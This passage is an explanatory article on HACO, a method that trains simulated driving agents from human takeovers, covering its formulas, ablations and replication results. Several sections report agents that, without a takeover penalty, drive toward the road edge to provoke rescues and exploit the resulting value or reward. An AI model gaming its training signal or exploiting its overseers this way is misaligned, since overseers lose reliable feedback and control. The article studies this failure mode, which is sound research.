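# Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO): learning to drive from human takeovers

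## What problem does learning from human takeovers address?

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) trains a program to drive a car while a person watches and takes over when the program is about to make a mistake. Quanyi Li, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou introduced it in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2022. The program, or *agent*, learns from the takeovers and from its own driving between them, without ever receiving a score for its driving. All the experiments used driving simulators.

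HACO addresses problems with the two usual ways of teaching a program to drive. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, so it crashes along the way, and it needs a carefully designed score to measure how well it drives. In imitation learning, the program copies recorded human driving and tends to fail in situations the recordings don't cover.

### Policies, values and temporal-difference learning

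A car is approaching a broken-down vehicle in its lane. At each step, the agent driving it reads a *state* $s$ (the car's speed, heading and distance to the obstacle) and picks an *action* $a$ (a setting of the steering and pedals). The agent picks actions according to its *policy* $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Here, a half-trained policy might assign probability 0.7 to changing lanes and 0.3 to staying in the lane.

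Reinforcement learning improves the policy using a *reward*, a number that the designers assign to each step. The goal is to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A *value function* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If these estimates are good, the policy can learn to drive by shifting toward actions with high value.

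Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard way to get those estimates without waiting for the end of the drive. It moves the value of one step toward a target built from the next step:

$$\text{target for } Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy picks there. Suppose that hitting the broken-down vehicle gives a reward of −5, every other reward on this stretch is 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Holding the lane at the last step before impact has a value of −5. One step earlier, the target is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 if the policy would keep holding the lane, and one step before that it is −4.05. Over many updates, the penalty spreads back along the road until holding the lane has a negative value even where there is still room to steer away. HACO keeps this backward spread but removes $r$ from the target.

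### The trouble with trial and error

In the example, the −5 enters the calculation only because the car hit something. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings cannot learn to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The paper defines certain events in three Atari games as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Heavy penalties reduced the number, but not to zero. In Pong, the agent kept returning to the forbidden part of the screen because it periodically forgot the penalty and had to learn it again.

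They had a person block catastrophic actions for the first 4.5 hours, then replaced the person with a classifier trained to copy those decisions. This prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but not in Road Runner. The agent still learned to play from the game's score.

Learning to drive by reinforcement learning also takes a lot of practice. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained a driver in a simulated city for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, and described this as little data by the standards of the field.

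Someone also has to write the reward function. Good driving means reaching the destination without hitting anything, while obeying the law, keeping passengers comfortable and leaving room for other road users, and these aims conflict. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that the right balance also depends on region, weather and type of road. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive instead of the outcomes that matter. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

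The reward in MetaDrive, the simulator behind most of HACO's results, is hard to defend for real traffic. As Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) describe it in *MetaDrive*, the car gets one point per metre of forward progress, up to a tenth of a point per step for speed, 10 points for arriving and −5 for a crash. A crash therefore cancels out five metres of progress and forfeits any reward from the rest of the road. Just short of the destination, the difference between crashing and arriving is 15 points, the same as the reward for fifteen metres of progress. The paper leaves better reward engineering to future work.

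### The trouble with copying

Imitation learning needs no reward, and its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, also needs no risky practice. A neural network learns from recordings of human driving to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded state.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain the problem in terms of the states a driver can reach. A good driver stays close to the middle of the lane and at a sensible distance from other cars, so the recordings cover only a small set of states. The network copies the driver slightly imperfectly, and sooner or later the car drifts half a metre toward the kerb. Because the recordings contain no example of steering back from there, the network's output becomes unpredictable, and the next error can carry the car further out. This mismatch between the states the network learned from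 and those it meets when it drives is called *distribution shift*.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed the classic fix, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), and tested it on steering in a kart-racing game. The learner does part of the driving, an expert supplies the correct action for every state that comes up, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far, which now includes states at the edge of the road.

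But DAgger works poorly with a human expert. Labelling every state is exhausting, as Zhang and Cho point out, and people steer poorly when the car does not respond to them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) add in *HG-DAgger* that a half-trained policy partly or fully controls the car while the expert is labelling. DAgger can also give the expert control at random steps, but this switching feels like a lag in the controls to the driver, who then gives worse labels.

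### How a takeover works

Alternatively, the person can take full control of the car for as long as they want. HACO uses a version of this approach in training.

1. The agent reads the state $s$ and proposes an action $a_n$.
2. The person, hands on a steering wheel, watches the simulated road and decides whether to let the agent carry on.
3. If the person does nothing, the car executes $a_n$. If trouble is coming, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel, steers and works the pedals, and the car executes the human action $a_h$.
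4. During the takeover the agent goes on proposing actions, which have no effect on the car, and the software stores them next to the human ones. Once the danger is past, the person hands control back.

So two drivers produce the training data between them. Li and colleagues write this mixture, the *behaviour policy*, as

$$\pi_b(a|s) = \pi_n(a|s)\,\bigl(1 - I(s,a)\bigr) + \pi_h(a|s)\,G(s), \qquad G(s) = \int I(s,a')\,\pi_n(a'|s)\,da'$$

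where $\pi_n$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_h$ the person's. $I(s,a)$ equals 1 if the person would reject action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. $G(s)$ is the total probability that the agent proposes something the person rejects. In words, an action can reach the car in two ways: either the agent proposes it and the person lets it through, or the agent proposes something unacceptable and the person chooses this action instead.

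If the agent changes lanes with probability 0.7 and holds its lane with probability 0.3, and the person rejects holding the lane and always changes lanes, then $G(s)$ is 0.3 and the behaviour policy changes lanes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. The car never hits the obstacle during training, even though the agent on its own would choose the wrong action three times in ten. We can therefore learn little from a clean training record about how the agent drives alone, so the researchers have to test it without the person.

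The formula also idealises the supervisor by treating a takeover as a judgement on one proposed action. In practice, the person sees only the car's movement, slightly late, and keeps the wheel for a while after taking over, whatever the agent proposes next. Takeovers also work only while the danger can still be avoided. Saunders and colleagues limited their experiments to catastrophes that a last-moment correction can avert, and they note that driving involves both these and catastrophes that need earlier action.

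### What earlier methods left unused

A takeover gives the learner more information than a demonstration because it pairs the human's action with the agent action it replaced, in a state that the agent's own driving helped bring about. Periods without takeovers are also informative, since the person was watching and did not intervene. Earlier methods used different parts of this information.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) is the simplest of these methods. Kelly and colleagues let the person decide when to take control and when to give it back, and the only new training data were the person's actions while in control. They began with a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded human actions, then refined it over five rounds with about 2,000 new actions per round. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, in simulation and then in a real car with simulated obstacles and a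 safety driver. They also used the moments of takeover to set a warning threshold for the policy's uncertainty. But the policy did not learn from the agent's own driving, either the parts that went well or the actions the person overrode.

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) trains on the agent's own actions as well as the human takeovers. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* for a simulated robot arm that had to thread a rod through a ring or load a coffee machine, with operators taking over through a smartphone. They argued that discarding the agent's data lets the next policy change too much and make new mistakes that the existing corrections do not cover. IWR therefore stores takeover steps and agent steps separately and trains the policy to copy equal numbers of each. If takeovers make up a tenth of the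 data, each takeover step counts nine times as much as an agent step.

IWR learns from the agent's free driving, although Li and colleagues say that neither it nor HG-DAgger does. But IWR has no way to mark an action as bad. It copies the agent's free driving, including the steps just before a takeover, some of which presumably caused the trouble. It also ignores the difference between what the agent proposed during a takeover and what the person did.

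HACO's direct predecessor is Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), from the same research group. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) compare it to a learner driver with an instructor in the next seat, but their instructor is a guardian program trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. A *switch function* lets the agent's proposed action through if the guardian's policy gives it at least a set probability $\eta$, and otherwise the guardian acts. The agent learns from an ordinary TD target that includes the simulator's reward. In states where the guardian took over, an extra term raises the value of the guardian's actions and lowers the value of the agent's.

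This arrangement lets an agent collect the guardian's high rewards by driving badly enough to keep the guardian in control. EGPO prevents this by penalising the agent when takeovers exceed a limit per episode. Without that penalty, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road.

EGPO also moves some of the danger to the guardian's training instead of removing it. Peng and colleagues trained the guardian through long reinforcement learning in the simulator, with doubled penalties for crashes and hand-made penalties for dangerous actions. The method therefore relied on a written reward for both the guardian and the agent. Two of their side experiments suggested that both rewards might be avoidable. With the agent's reward fixed at zero, EGPO's success rate in tests fell only from 85% to 79%. In a small trial on a single map, a human supervisor replaced the guardian program,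 and the agent learned to drive in 15,000 steps.

HACO builds on both results. A person replaces the guardian, that person's judgement replaces the switch function, and training no longer uses the environment reward. Because human supervisors react late and programs do not, HACO also changes how it penalises the actions that trigger takeovers. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023), the paper on HACO's main successor, likewise describes HACO as EGPO with a real person in place of the trained expert.

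Human takeovers have since spread well beyond driving. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training real robots, keeps human takeovers as a safety backstop but lets a second learning agent make the routine decisions about when and how to intervene.

### The two simulators

MetaDrive builds its roads by joining random blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, then adds traffic. For HACO, the researchers also scattered cones and warning triangles on the road. The agent receives 240 distances to nearby objects rather than a picture, like the readings of a laser scanner with a 50-metre range. It also receives the car's speed, heading and steering, and the direction of the next points on its route. It controls steering, acceleration and braking.

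Li and colleagues trained the agent on 50 generated scenes and tested it on 50 others without human help. Using separate scenes guards against mistaking a memorised road for driving skill, a real risk because agents trained on a single MetaDrive map did much worse on new ones. The test is weaker evidence of how the agent would drive on real streets. In MetaDrive's own benchmarks, training on a greater variety of generated roads did not improve driving on scenes rebuilt from real traffic recordings.

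CARLA is an open-source city simulator with pedestrians, weather and realistic graphics, and researchers still use it as a standard platform (*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). HACO trained its agent in CARLA's Town 1, which had 2.9 kilometres of road in the original release, and tested it in Town 2, which had 1.4. In CARLA, the agent's input was a simplified image, a view from above in which the simulator had already labelled each part of the scene. The agent had to learn to drive from this view, but it didn't have to do the harder job of recognising cars and lanes through a camera.

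## How does HACO learn to drive without a reward?

HACO replaces the reward with two learned scores, both built from takeovers. The *proxy value* $Q(s,a)$ rates how well an action fits the person's driving, including where the action leads. The *intervention value* $Q^{int}(s,a)$ predicts how much the takeovers still to come will cost the agent. Li and colleagues train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

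$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{int}(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

This objective trains the agent to prefer actions with a high proxy value and a low expected takeover cost. The middle term, the *entropy* $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, measures how random the policy is and acts as a bonus for trying different actions.

The simulator still computes a reward, but the code that Li and colleagues released hides it from the agent. During training, the code repeatedly draws batches of 1,024 stored steps and uses them to update the proxy value, the intervention value and the policy in turn.

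### Scoring actions from takeovers

Take the car approaching a broken-down vehicle again. The agent proposes to hold its lane ($a_n$), and the person takes over and changes lanes ($a_h$). HACO adjusts the network that calculates $Q$ so as to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the stored steps:

$$I(s,a_n)\,\bigl[\,Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\,\bigr]$$

The factor $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, so only takeover steps count here. Shrinking the difference lowers the value of holding the lane and raises the value of changing lanes. If both values start at 0, a few updates might move them to −1 and +1. The person only has to take a different action, without stating how bad the agent's choice was.

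HACO makes this comparison at every step of a takeover, including later steps, when some of the agent's proposals will be good. If the agent proposes nearly the same steering as the person, the two actions have nearly equal values, and lowering one value almost cancels the effect of raising the other.

The formula comes from *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent cannot try an action that is missing from the recordings. If its network overestimates the value of that action, the policy shifts towards it, and no experience corrects the mistake. CQL therefore lowers the estimated values of the actions the policy would choose and raises those of the recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues proved that if this correction is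 strong enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, not exceed its true value.

CQL still uses a reward, though. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ordinary TD error anchors the values of recorded actions, so the correction mostly lowers the values of other actions. HACO keeps the correction but drops the reward, so its values have no true return to match and the proof doesn't carry over. A proxy value is meaningful only relative to the values of other actions, so a value of 3 doesn't correspond to any number of metres driven or crashes avoided.

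EGPO also adds a CQL term in states where the guardian took over, but the term matters much less than in HACO. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell only from 85% to 80%, because the agent could still learn from the simulator's reward. In HACO, all the proxy value's information about good driving comes from comparing human and agent actions.

### Carrying the values back along the road

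By itself, the comparison covers only the states in which someone took over. To drive well, the agent also needs to know which actions lead to those states. HACO gets this from TD learning, with the reward removed from the target:

$$y = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\bigl[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_n(a'|s')\,\bigr]$$

Training then reduces the squared difference between $y$ and $Q(s,\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is the action the car carried out, whether the agent's or the person's. The term with $\alpha$ comes from the entropy bonus. Without it, the formula sets an action's value to $\gamma$ times the value of the action the agent would take next.

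Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. Suppose the agent reaches a state with a value of 5, with no takeovers or entropy bonuses along the way. An action ten steps earlier gets a value of 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.5, which is roughly 90% of the state's value. The simulators advance ten steps per second, so that action came one second earlier. An action five seconds earlier gets about 60%, and one ten seconds earlier gets 37%. This makes the agent's free driving useful for training, because the actions in an uneventful stretch gain value if they lead to a high-value state, even though no one labelled them.

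Without a reward, TD learning can spread the information from human takeovers but can't add any. If every value were 0, the TD target (leaving out the entropy term) would also be 0 everywhere, so there would be no error to correct.

Together, the comparison and the TD target can also act as a reward for human driving, an effect that Li and colleagues do not state explicitly. At a takeover step, the network minimises $(y - Q)^2 - Q$ for the human action, and the minimum is at $Q = y + \tfrac{1}{2}$. If the network could set each value separately, this would be equivalent to adding a reward of one half to every step of human driving and none to free driving. The paper's settings include what appears to be a weight of 10 on the comparison, which would raise this bonus to 5.

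The agent's overridden action has the opposite problem. The car never carried it out in that state, so no TD target holds its value in place, and the comparison can go on pushing it down. (HACO's successor, Proxy Value Propagation or PVP, fixes this by giving both actions target values.)

Li and colleagues did not test HACO without TD learning. The closest evidence comes from PVP, which also uses TD learning without a reward. When Peng and colleagues removed TD learning from PVP, its success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%. They seem to have run that variant only once, but the drop is large, and it fits the explanation that takeover states cover too little of the road for the agent to learn from them alone.

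Li and colleagues also mapped the values HACO had learned. They placed the car by hand at different positions in four scenes and coloured each position by the proxy value of the action the policy chose there. Values were low close to a merging car and around a row of cones. At an intersection with no clear edge to the path, low values still formed a boundary. In another scene, the agent could pass a vehicle on either side, and values were much higher on the right, which Li and colleagues attributed to the person's own preference. The maps illustrate what a proxy value is, but four selected scenes give little evidence of how often the values are wrong.

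### Keeping the agent exploring

The backward spread works only if the agent sometimes reaches the states with high values. An agent that settles early on one way of driving might rarely get there. HACO therefore rewards variety, using the same entropy technique as EGPO. For a policy with a few possible actions, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

The half-trained agent that changes lanes with probability 0.7 and holds its lane with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61. If it chose each action half the time, the entropy would be 0.69, the maximum for two actions. If it always chose the same action, the entropy would be 0. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so HACO uses the continuous version of this formula, in which a wider spread of actions gives a higher entropy.

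In the policy's objective, the bonus favours choosing among several actions rather than settling on one. In the TD target above, it raises the value of states where the policy's choice of action is still varied. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the proxy value.

Random actions would be dangerous in an unsupervised car, but here a person takes over when an action looks unsafe, and the takeover lowers that action's value. Li and colleagues describe the bonus as applying when the agent drives freely, but their formulas also apply it to takeover steps.

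There is little evidence on whether randomness in the policy helps HACO. Peng and colleagues later trained a version of HACO in CARLA whose policy always chose the same action in a given state. It reached its destination in 20% of test episodes, compared with 40% for the ordinary version, but it covered almost as much of the route (49% compared with 52%). Randomness may have helped a little, but this comparison is too limited to confirm it, since each figure seems to come from one run.

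### Why takeovers need a cost

An agent that maximised only the proxy value and the entropy could score well by getting into dangerous situations. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, the person takes over and steers back. The person's actions gain value, and TD learning passes that value back to the steps before the takeover, including the drift. The comparison lowers the value of the action that the person overrode, but not the value of the earlier drift. The hidden bonus for human driving gives the agent a further incentive to cause takeovers.

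Li and colleagues explain the same problem by pointing out that the proxy value describes the driving of the behaviour policy, the mixture of agent and person that produced the stored data. A state can therefore look good even if it is safe only because someone will rescue the car. The policy shifts towards whatever has a high value, and these values depend on a rescuer who will be absent in the test. This requires no intention on the agent's part, although Li and colleagues describe it as learning to abuse human intervention deliberately.

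To test this, the researchers trained HACO without the intervention value. The agent drove straight toward the edge of the road and never reached its destination. Its success rate was 0.00, compared with 0.83 for the full method, and its average return in the tests was 85, compared with 349. They ran this ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method) only once, because each run requires a person's time.

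One run would be weak evidence on its own, but EGPO had already failed in the same way when Peng and colleagues removed its takeover penalty. Its success rate was 0.00 in all five runs. EGPO's agent also received the simulator's reward, so a reward for good driving does not prevent the problem.

Peng and colleagues considered giving a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each agent action that the person overrode, then running ordinary TD learning. But a TD target needs the next state, which is unknown for an overridden action because the car never carried it out. Testing the action on a real road would defeat the purpose of the takeover, so only the +1 reward can be used. In their preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful however much the person helped, because it could keep earning +1 by misbehaving until the person took control.

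HACO's comparison gets round the missing next state by working on the two actions directly. It then deals with provoked takeovers through a separate value function:

$$Q^{int}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q^{int}(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

$C(s,a)$ is the *intervention cost*, which is positive when an action triggers a takeover and 0 on all other steps. The formula has the same form as ordinary TD learning, with the cost in place of the reward. HACO is reward-free in that the simulator supplies no reward, but the person's takeovers produce a penalty that works much like one.

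Suppose that drifting towards the edge has a proxy value of 4, staying in the lane has 3.5, and the drift leads to a takeover with a cost of 1 ten steps later. The intervention value of the drift is then about 0.9. Subtracting it leaves 3.1 for the drift and 3.5 for the lane, so the policy stays in the lane. With a proxy value of 5 for the drift, the penalty would not be enough. (The numbers are made up, and the entropy is the same for both.)

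A weakness of HACO's design is that nothing in its formula ensures that the penalty for takeovers is large enough. The formula subtracts the intervention value with a fixed weight of one, and whether that is enough depends on the scale of the proxy values, which has no natural unit. EGPO instead set a limit on takeovers and kept increasing the penalty while they stayed above it. In HACO's main experiments the fixed weight worked, since takeovers became rarer during training.

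The intervention value also depends on the person being there. At a takeover, the stored next state is the one the person steered to. $Q^{int}$ therefore estimates how much help the agent will need, not the damage that would follow without it. A takeover that prevents a head-on collision can count as much as one that corrects a clumsy turn.

### Calculating the intervention cost

The simplest penalty, a fixed 1 for every takeover, can fall on the wrong action because people take time to react. Suppose the agent accelerates towards the broken-down vehicle, and the person notices and reaches for the paddle. At ten steps per second, a half-second delay covers five steps. By then the agent may have started to brake, in which case the penalty would fall on the braking rather than the acceleration.

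A display of the agent's next action would not help either, according to Peng and colleagues, since a driver has no time to read it. Li and colleagues instead make the cost depend on how far the agent's action differs from the human one:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\mathsf T} a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two actions. If we draw each action as an arrow, with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other, the cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cost is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

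Suppose the agent steers right while accelerating, (0.5, 0.5), and the person takes over and steers left with the same acceleration, (−0.5, 0.5). The numerator is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the cost is 1. If the agent had already begun braking, (0, −0.5), and the person braked harder, (0, −1), the two actions would point in the same direction and the cost would be 0, so the late takeover wouldn't penalize the agent for a correct action.

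HACO applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover, which it detects by checking that the person was not in control one step earlier. Li and colleagues reason that the person took over because of the agent's action at that step, not its later proposals. The total cost therefore depends on how often takeovers begin and how far the person's and agent's actions differ at that moment, but not on how long each takeover lasts.

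Li and colleagues compared the cosine cost with a constant cost of 1. The agent trained with the constant cost stayed at its starting point in the tests and had a success rate of 0.00. However, its average return of 23 suggests that it sometimes moved a little, since a car that makes no progress earns no return. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to mistimed takeovers, which would make it hard for the agent to learn which actions were wrong.

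That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the two penalties differ in size as well as in how they treat late reactions. When the two actions roughly agree, the penalty for a takeover is close to 0 under the cosine formula and 1 under the constant one. The agent may have stayed parked because the total penalty was too heavy. A run with a smaller constant, such as 0.2, would help to tell these explanations apart. This ablation, too, was run only once.

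The cosine cost also doesn't identify the action at fault. If the agent speeds towards an obstacle for a second and brakes just as the person takes over, the cost is 0, so TD learning has no cost to propagate back to the speeding.

A further weakness comes from the geometry: the cosine ignores the length of the arrows, and so the strength of the actions. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from putting numbers into their formula:

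| Agent (steering, acceleration) | Person (steering, acceleration) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1): full acceleration | (0, 0.1): gentle acceleration | 0 |
| (0, 0.1): gentle acceleration | (0, −0.1): gentle braking | 2 |
| (0, 1): full acceleration | (0, −1): full braking | 2 |

An agent that floors the pedal where the person would barely touch it receives no penalty, but a small disagreement about whether to speed up or slow down receives the same penalty as the largest possible one. The formula is also undefined if either action is exactly (0, 0), with the wheel straight and no pedal pressed.

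The proxy value partly compensates for this. In the first row, the comparison still lowers the value of full acceleration and raises that of gentle acceleration, so the agent can learn to accelerate less. But this correction applies to the states during the takeover itself. For the seconds before it, the intervention value predicts no cost from the agent's excess speed.

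## How safe and effective was HACO in tests?

In its main test, HACO learned to drive in MetaDrive in about 50 minutes and then reached the destination in 83% of test drives without human help. Li and colleagues trained it three times, with one person supervising each 30,000-step run. The person drove for an average of 8,316 steps, or about 14 minutes, and watched for the rest.

The strongest competitors were two versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Both received the simulator's reward and learned by trial and error for a million steps. One used *reward shaping*, which subtracts from the reward for each crash. The other used a *Lagrangian* method, which adjusts the crash penalty during training to keep crashes under a set limit. Li and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common reinforcement learning algorithm,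 and the takeover methods HG-DAgger and IWR.

| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 training steps | Violations per test drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SAC, reward shaping | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | about 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 1,000,000 | about 24,340 | 24.3 | 3.41 | 0.69 |
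| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 2.38 | 0.04 |

HACO and SAC with reward shaping ended up driving about equally well. SAC was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across five runs versus 0.04 for HACO. HACO's main advantage was reaching that level with far less driving and far fewer crashes.

HACO's 83% success rate is the share of drives that reached the destination, whether or not they were safe. IWR averaged more than three violations per drive, so a crash does not end the drive. A person driving alone succeeded in 98% of drives and had 0.16 violations per drive, about a fifth as many as HACO.

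Recorded human driving was much less useful than HACO's takeovers, though it took slightly more of a person's time. Behavioural cloning from an hour of recordings succeeded in 1% of test drives, and conservative Q-learning trained on the same recordings succeeded in 11%.

### Why there were fewer crashes

HACO had 92 times fewer training violations than SAC with reward shaping, mostly because its training was 33 times shorter. Per step, HACO crashed only 2.8 times less often than this version of SAC and 1.8 times less often than the Lagrangian version.

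Human help shortened the training, so the total is still a fair measure of what HACO saves. But the person prevented fewer crashes than the total suggests. At ten steps per second, one violation per 1,000 steps is a crash every 100 seconds with a person watching and ready to take over, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

The rates also come from different stages of learning. SAC's average covers a million steps, including a long period when it could already drive, while HACO's covers only its first 50 minutes, when it was still a beginner. Comparing the first 30,000 steps of both would show more clearly how much the supervisor helped.

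Another reason the rates for HG-DAgger and IWR are uncertain is that their 50,000 steps include 30,000 steps of recorded human driving, which gave the policy its basic skills. If all the violations happened in the remaining 20,000 steps, the rates would be 1.9 for HG-DAgger and 3.9 for IWR. Even so, both methods had totals far closer to HACO's than to SAC's, which suggests that human supervision keeps the number of crashes low whether the policy is trained with HACO, HG-DAgger or IWR.

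### Slow driving and rare takeovers

SAC with reward shaping earned a higher average return than HACO in the tests (387 compared with 349), although the two reached the destination equally often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that HACO's agents drive timidly. They explain that people usually rescue the car by slowing it down, so the agent learns to drive slowly and yield often at intersections.

Two 2024 papers from a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison give more detail on how HACO drives. *HAIM-DRL* extends HACO with a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. In the one drive it plots, the HACO car stopped three times and sometimes braked sharply, while the HAIM-DRL car stopped once, to yield at a roundabout. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* combines human takeovers with standard models of how cars follow each other and change lanes. In its tests, HACO averaged 19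 km/h and SAC with reward shaping averaged 28 km/h, but HACO was no more passive. It overtook about eight vehicles over its test drives, while SAC overtook none.

HACO's performance also depends on how the person takes over. In Li and colleagues' tests, the success rate was 0.83 with frequent, short takeovers and 0.397 with rarer, longer ones. One likely reason is that HACO penalizes the agent only at the first step of a takeover, so a few long takeovers give it few penalties to learn from. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of frequency and length, and the researchers tried the rarer style only once. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* reports a similar drop for its own method, from 0.85 to 0.58, also from one run.

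With HACO, it seems counterproductive for a supervisor to intervene less often to save effort.

### Results in CARLA

In CARLA, HACO matched PPO's success rate with far less training, but both agents reached their destination in only 35% of test drives. HACO had trained for 8,000 steps, which took about 10 minutes, and PPO for 500,000. HACO's violation score in the tests was 11.8, compared with 80.8 for PPO.

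The experiment shows that HACO can learn from an image, not just from a list of distances. It is weaker evidence that HACO learns to drive well from images, because Li and colleagues report no variation between runs for either method and did not test SAC, the stronger competitor in MetaDrive.

More training may not have helped much. HACO trained for three times as many steps, 24,000, to reach the 40% success rate that Peng and colleagues reported in the PVP paper. That test should also have been easier, because the agent trained and drove in the same town.

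### Later attempts to repeat the results

HACO's developers later used it as a baseline for newer methods, and it did much worse than in the original tests. Peng and colleagues trained it in MetaDrive for 40,000 steps with three kinds of controls. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained it for 10,000 steps, a third of the original budget, with real people and with a simulated expert. The Wisconsin group's scores were much closer to the original results.

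| Experiment | Supervisor | Steps | Steps driven by supervisor | Training violations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | person, steering wheel | 30,000 | 28% | 30 | 0.83 |
| Peng and colleagues | person, steering wheel | 40,000 | 53% | 42 | 0.355 |
| Peng and colleagues | person, keyboard | 40,000 | 48% | 130 | 0.139 |
| Peng and colleagues | person, gamepad | 40,000 | 71% | 55 | 0.0 |
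| Cai and colleagues | person | 10,000 | 63% | not given | 0.11 |
| Cai and colleagues | simulated expert | 10,000 | 26% | not given | 0.36 |
| *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* | experienced person | 30,000 | 31% | 37 | 0.82 |
| *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* | amateur | 30,000 | 48% | 166 | 0.75 |

The last two rows are the best independent support for HACO. The experienced supervisors had driven in the simulator for at least 20 hours and the amateurs for less than one. Some of the paper's baseline figures exactly match those in the original HACO paper, so the researchers probably copied them. But its HACO figures differ from the original ones and include speeds and distances that Li and colleagues did not report.

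*HAIM-DRL* reports an even closer match, with a success rate of 0.83 and 30.05 training violations, but this is weak evidence because some of its figures may not be new measurements. Its PPO result in CARLA is identical to the original on every measure. Its success rate of 0.397 for rarer takeovers is also identical to the original, though it lists this as a result for its own method rather than for HACO. Two separate experiments with human supervisors would be unlikely to agree to three decimal places.

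The independent results also weaken the safety comparison. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, SAC with reward shaping had about 1,130 violations in a million steps, or 1.1 per 1,000. HACO had 1.2 per 1,000 with an experienced supervisor and 5.5 with an amateur. HACO still had far fewer violations in total than SAC, but only because it trained for much less time. SAC's rate may be low partly because it tended to wait for surrounding vehicles to pass before moving off.

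### Why the scores differ so much

Early testing partly explains the low score in the 2025 paper. According to *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, HACO took about 25,000 steps to reach stable performance, so a test after 10,000 steps mostly measures how fast it learns. Cai and colleagues also changed the takeovers so that the supervisor decided once per second whether to take over and, after taking over, kept control for the next ten steps.

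HACO trained for 10,000 more steps in the PVP paper's experiment than in the original, so lack of training can't explain its lower scores. Peng and colleagues also reported the best version of each agent found during training, which should have raised the scores. They attribute the differences between control devices to the extreme steering and pedal commands that a gamepad encourages. That may explain why the wheel worked best, but not why HACO scored 0.355 with a wheel when it had originally scored 0.83 with one.

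The studies used different supervisors. Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences and gaming experience, who practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives. The Wisconsin supervisors were amateurs, which might have lowered the scores, but the agents they trained still succeeded 75% of the time.

The PVP paper's experiment may also have been harder overall, since IWR did worse there too, with a success rate of 0.465 with a keyboard, compared with 0.64 originally. But IWR lost only about a quarter of its success rate, while HACO lost five-sixths with the same controls, so something seems to have affected HACO in particular.

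The training settings are a plausible cause. Peng and colleagues changed three of them:

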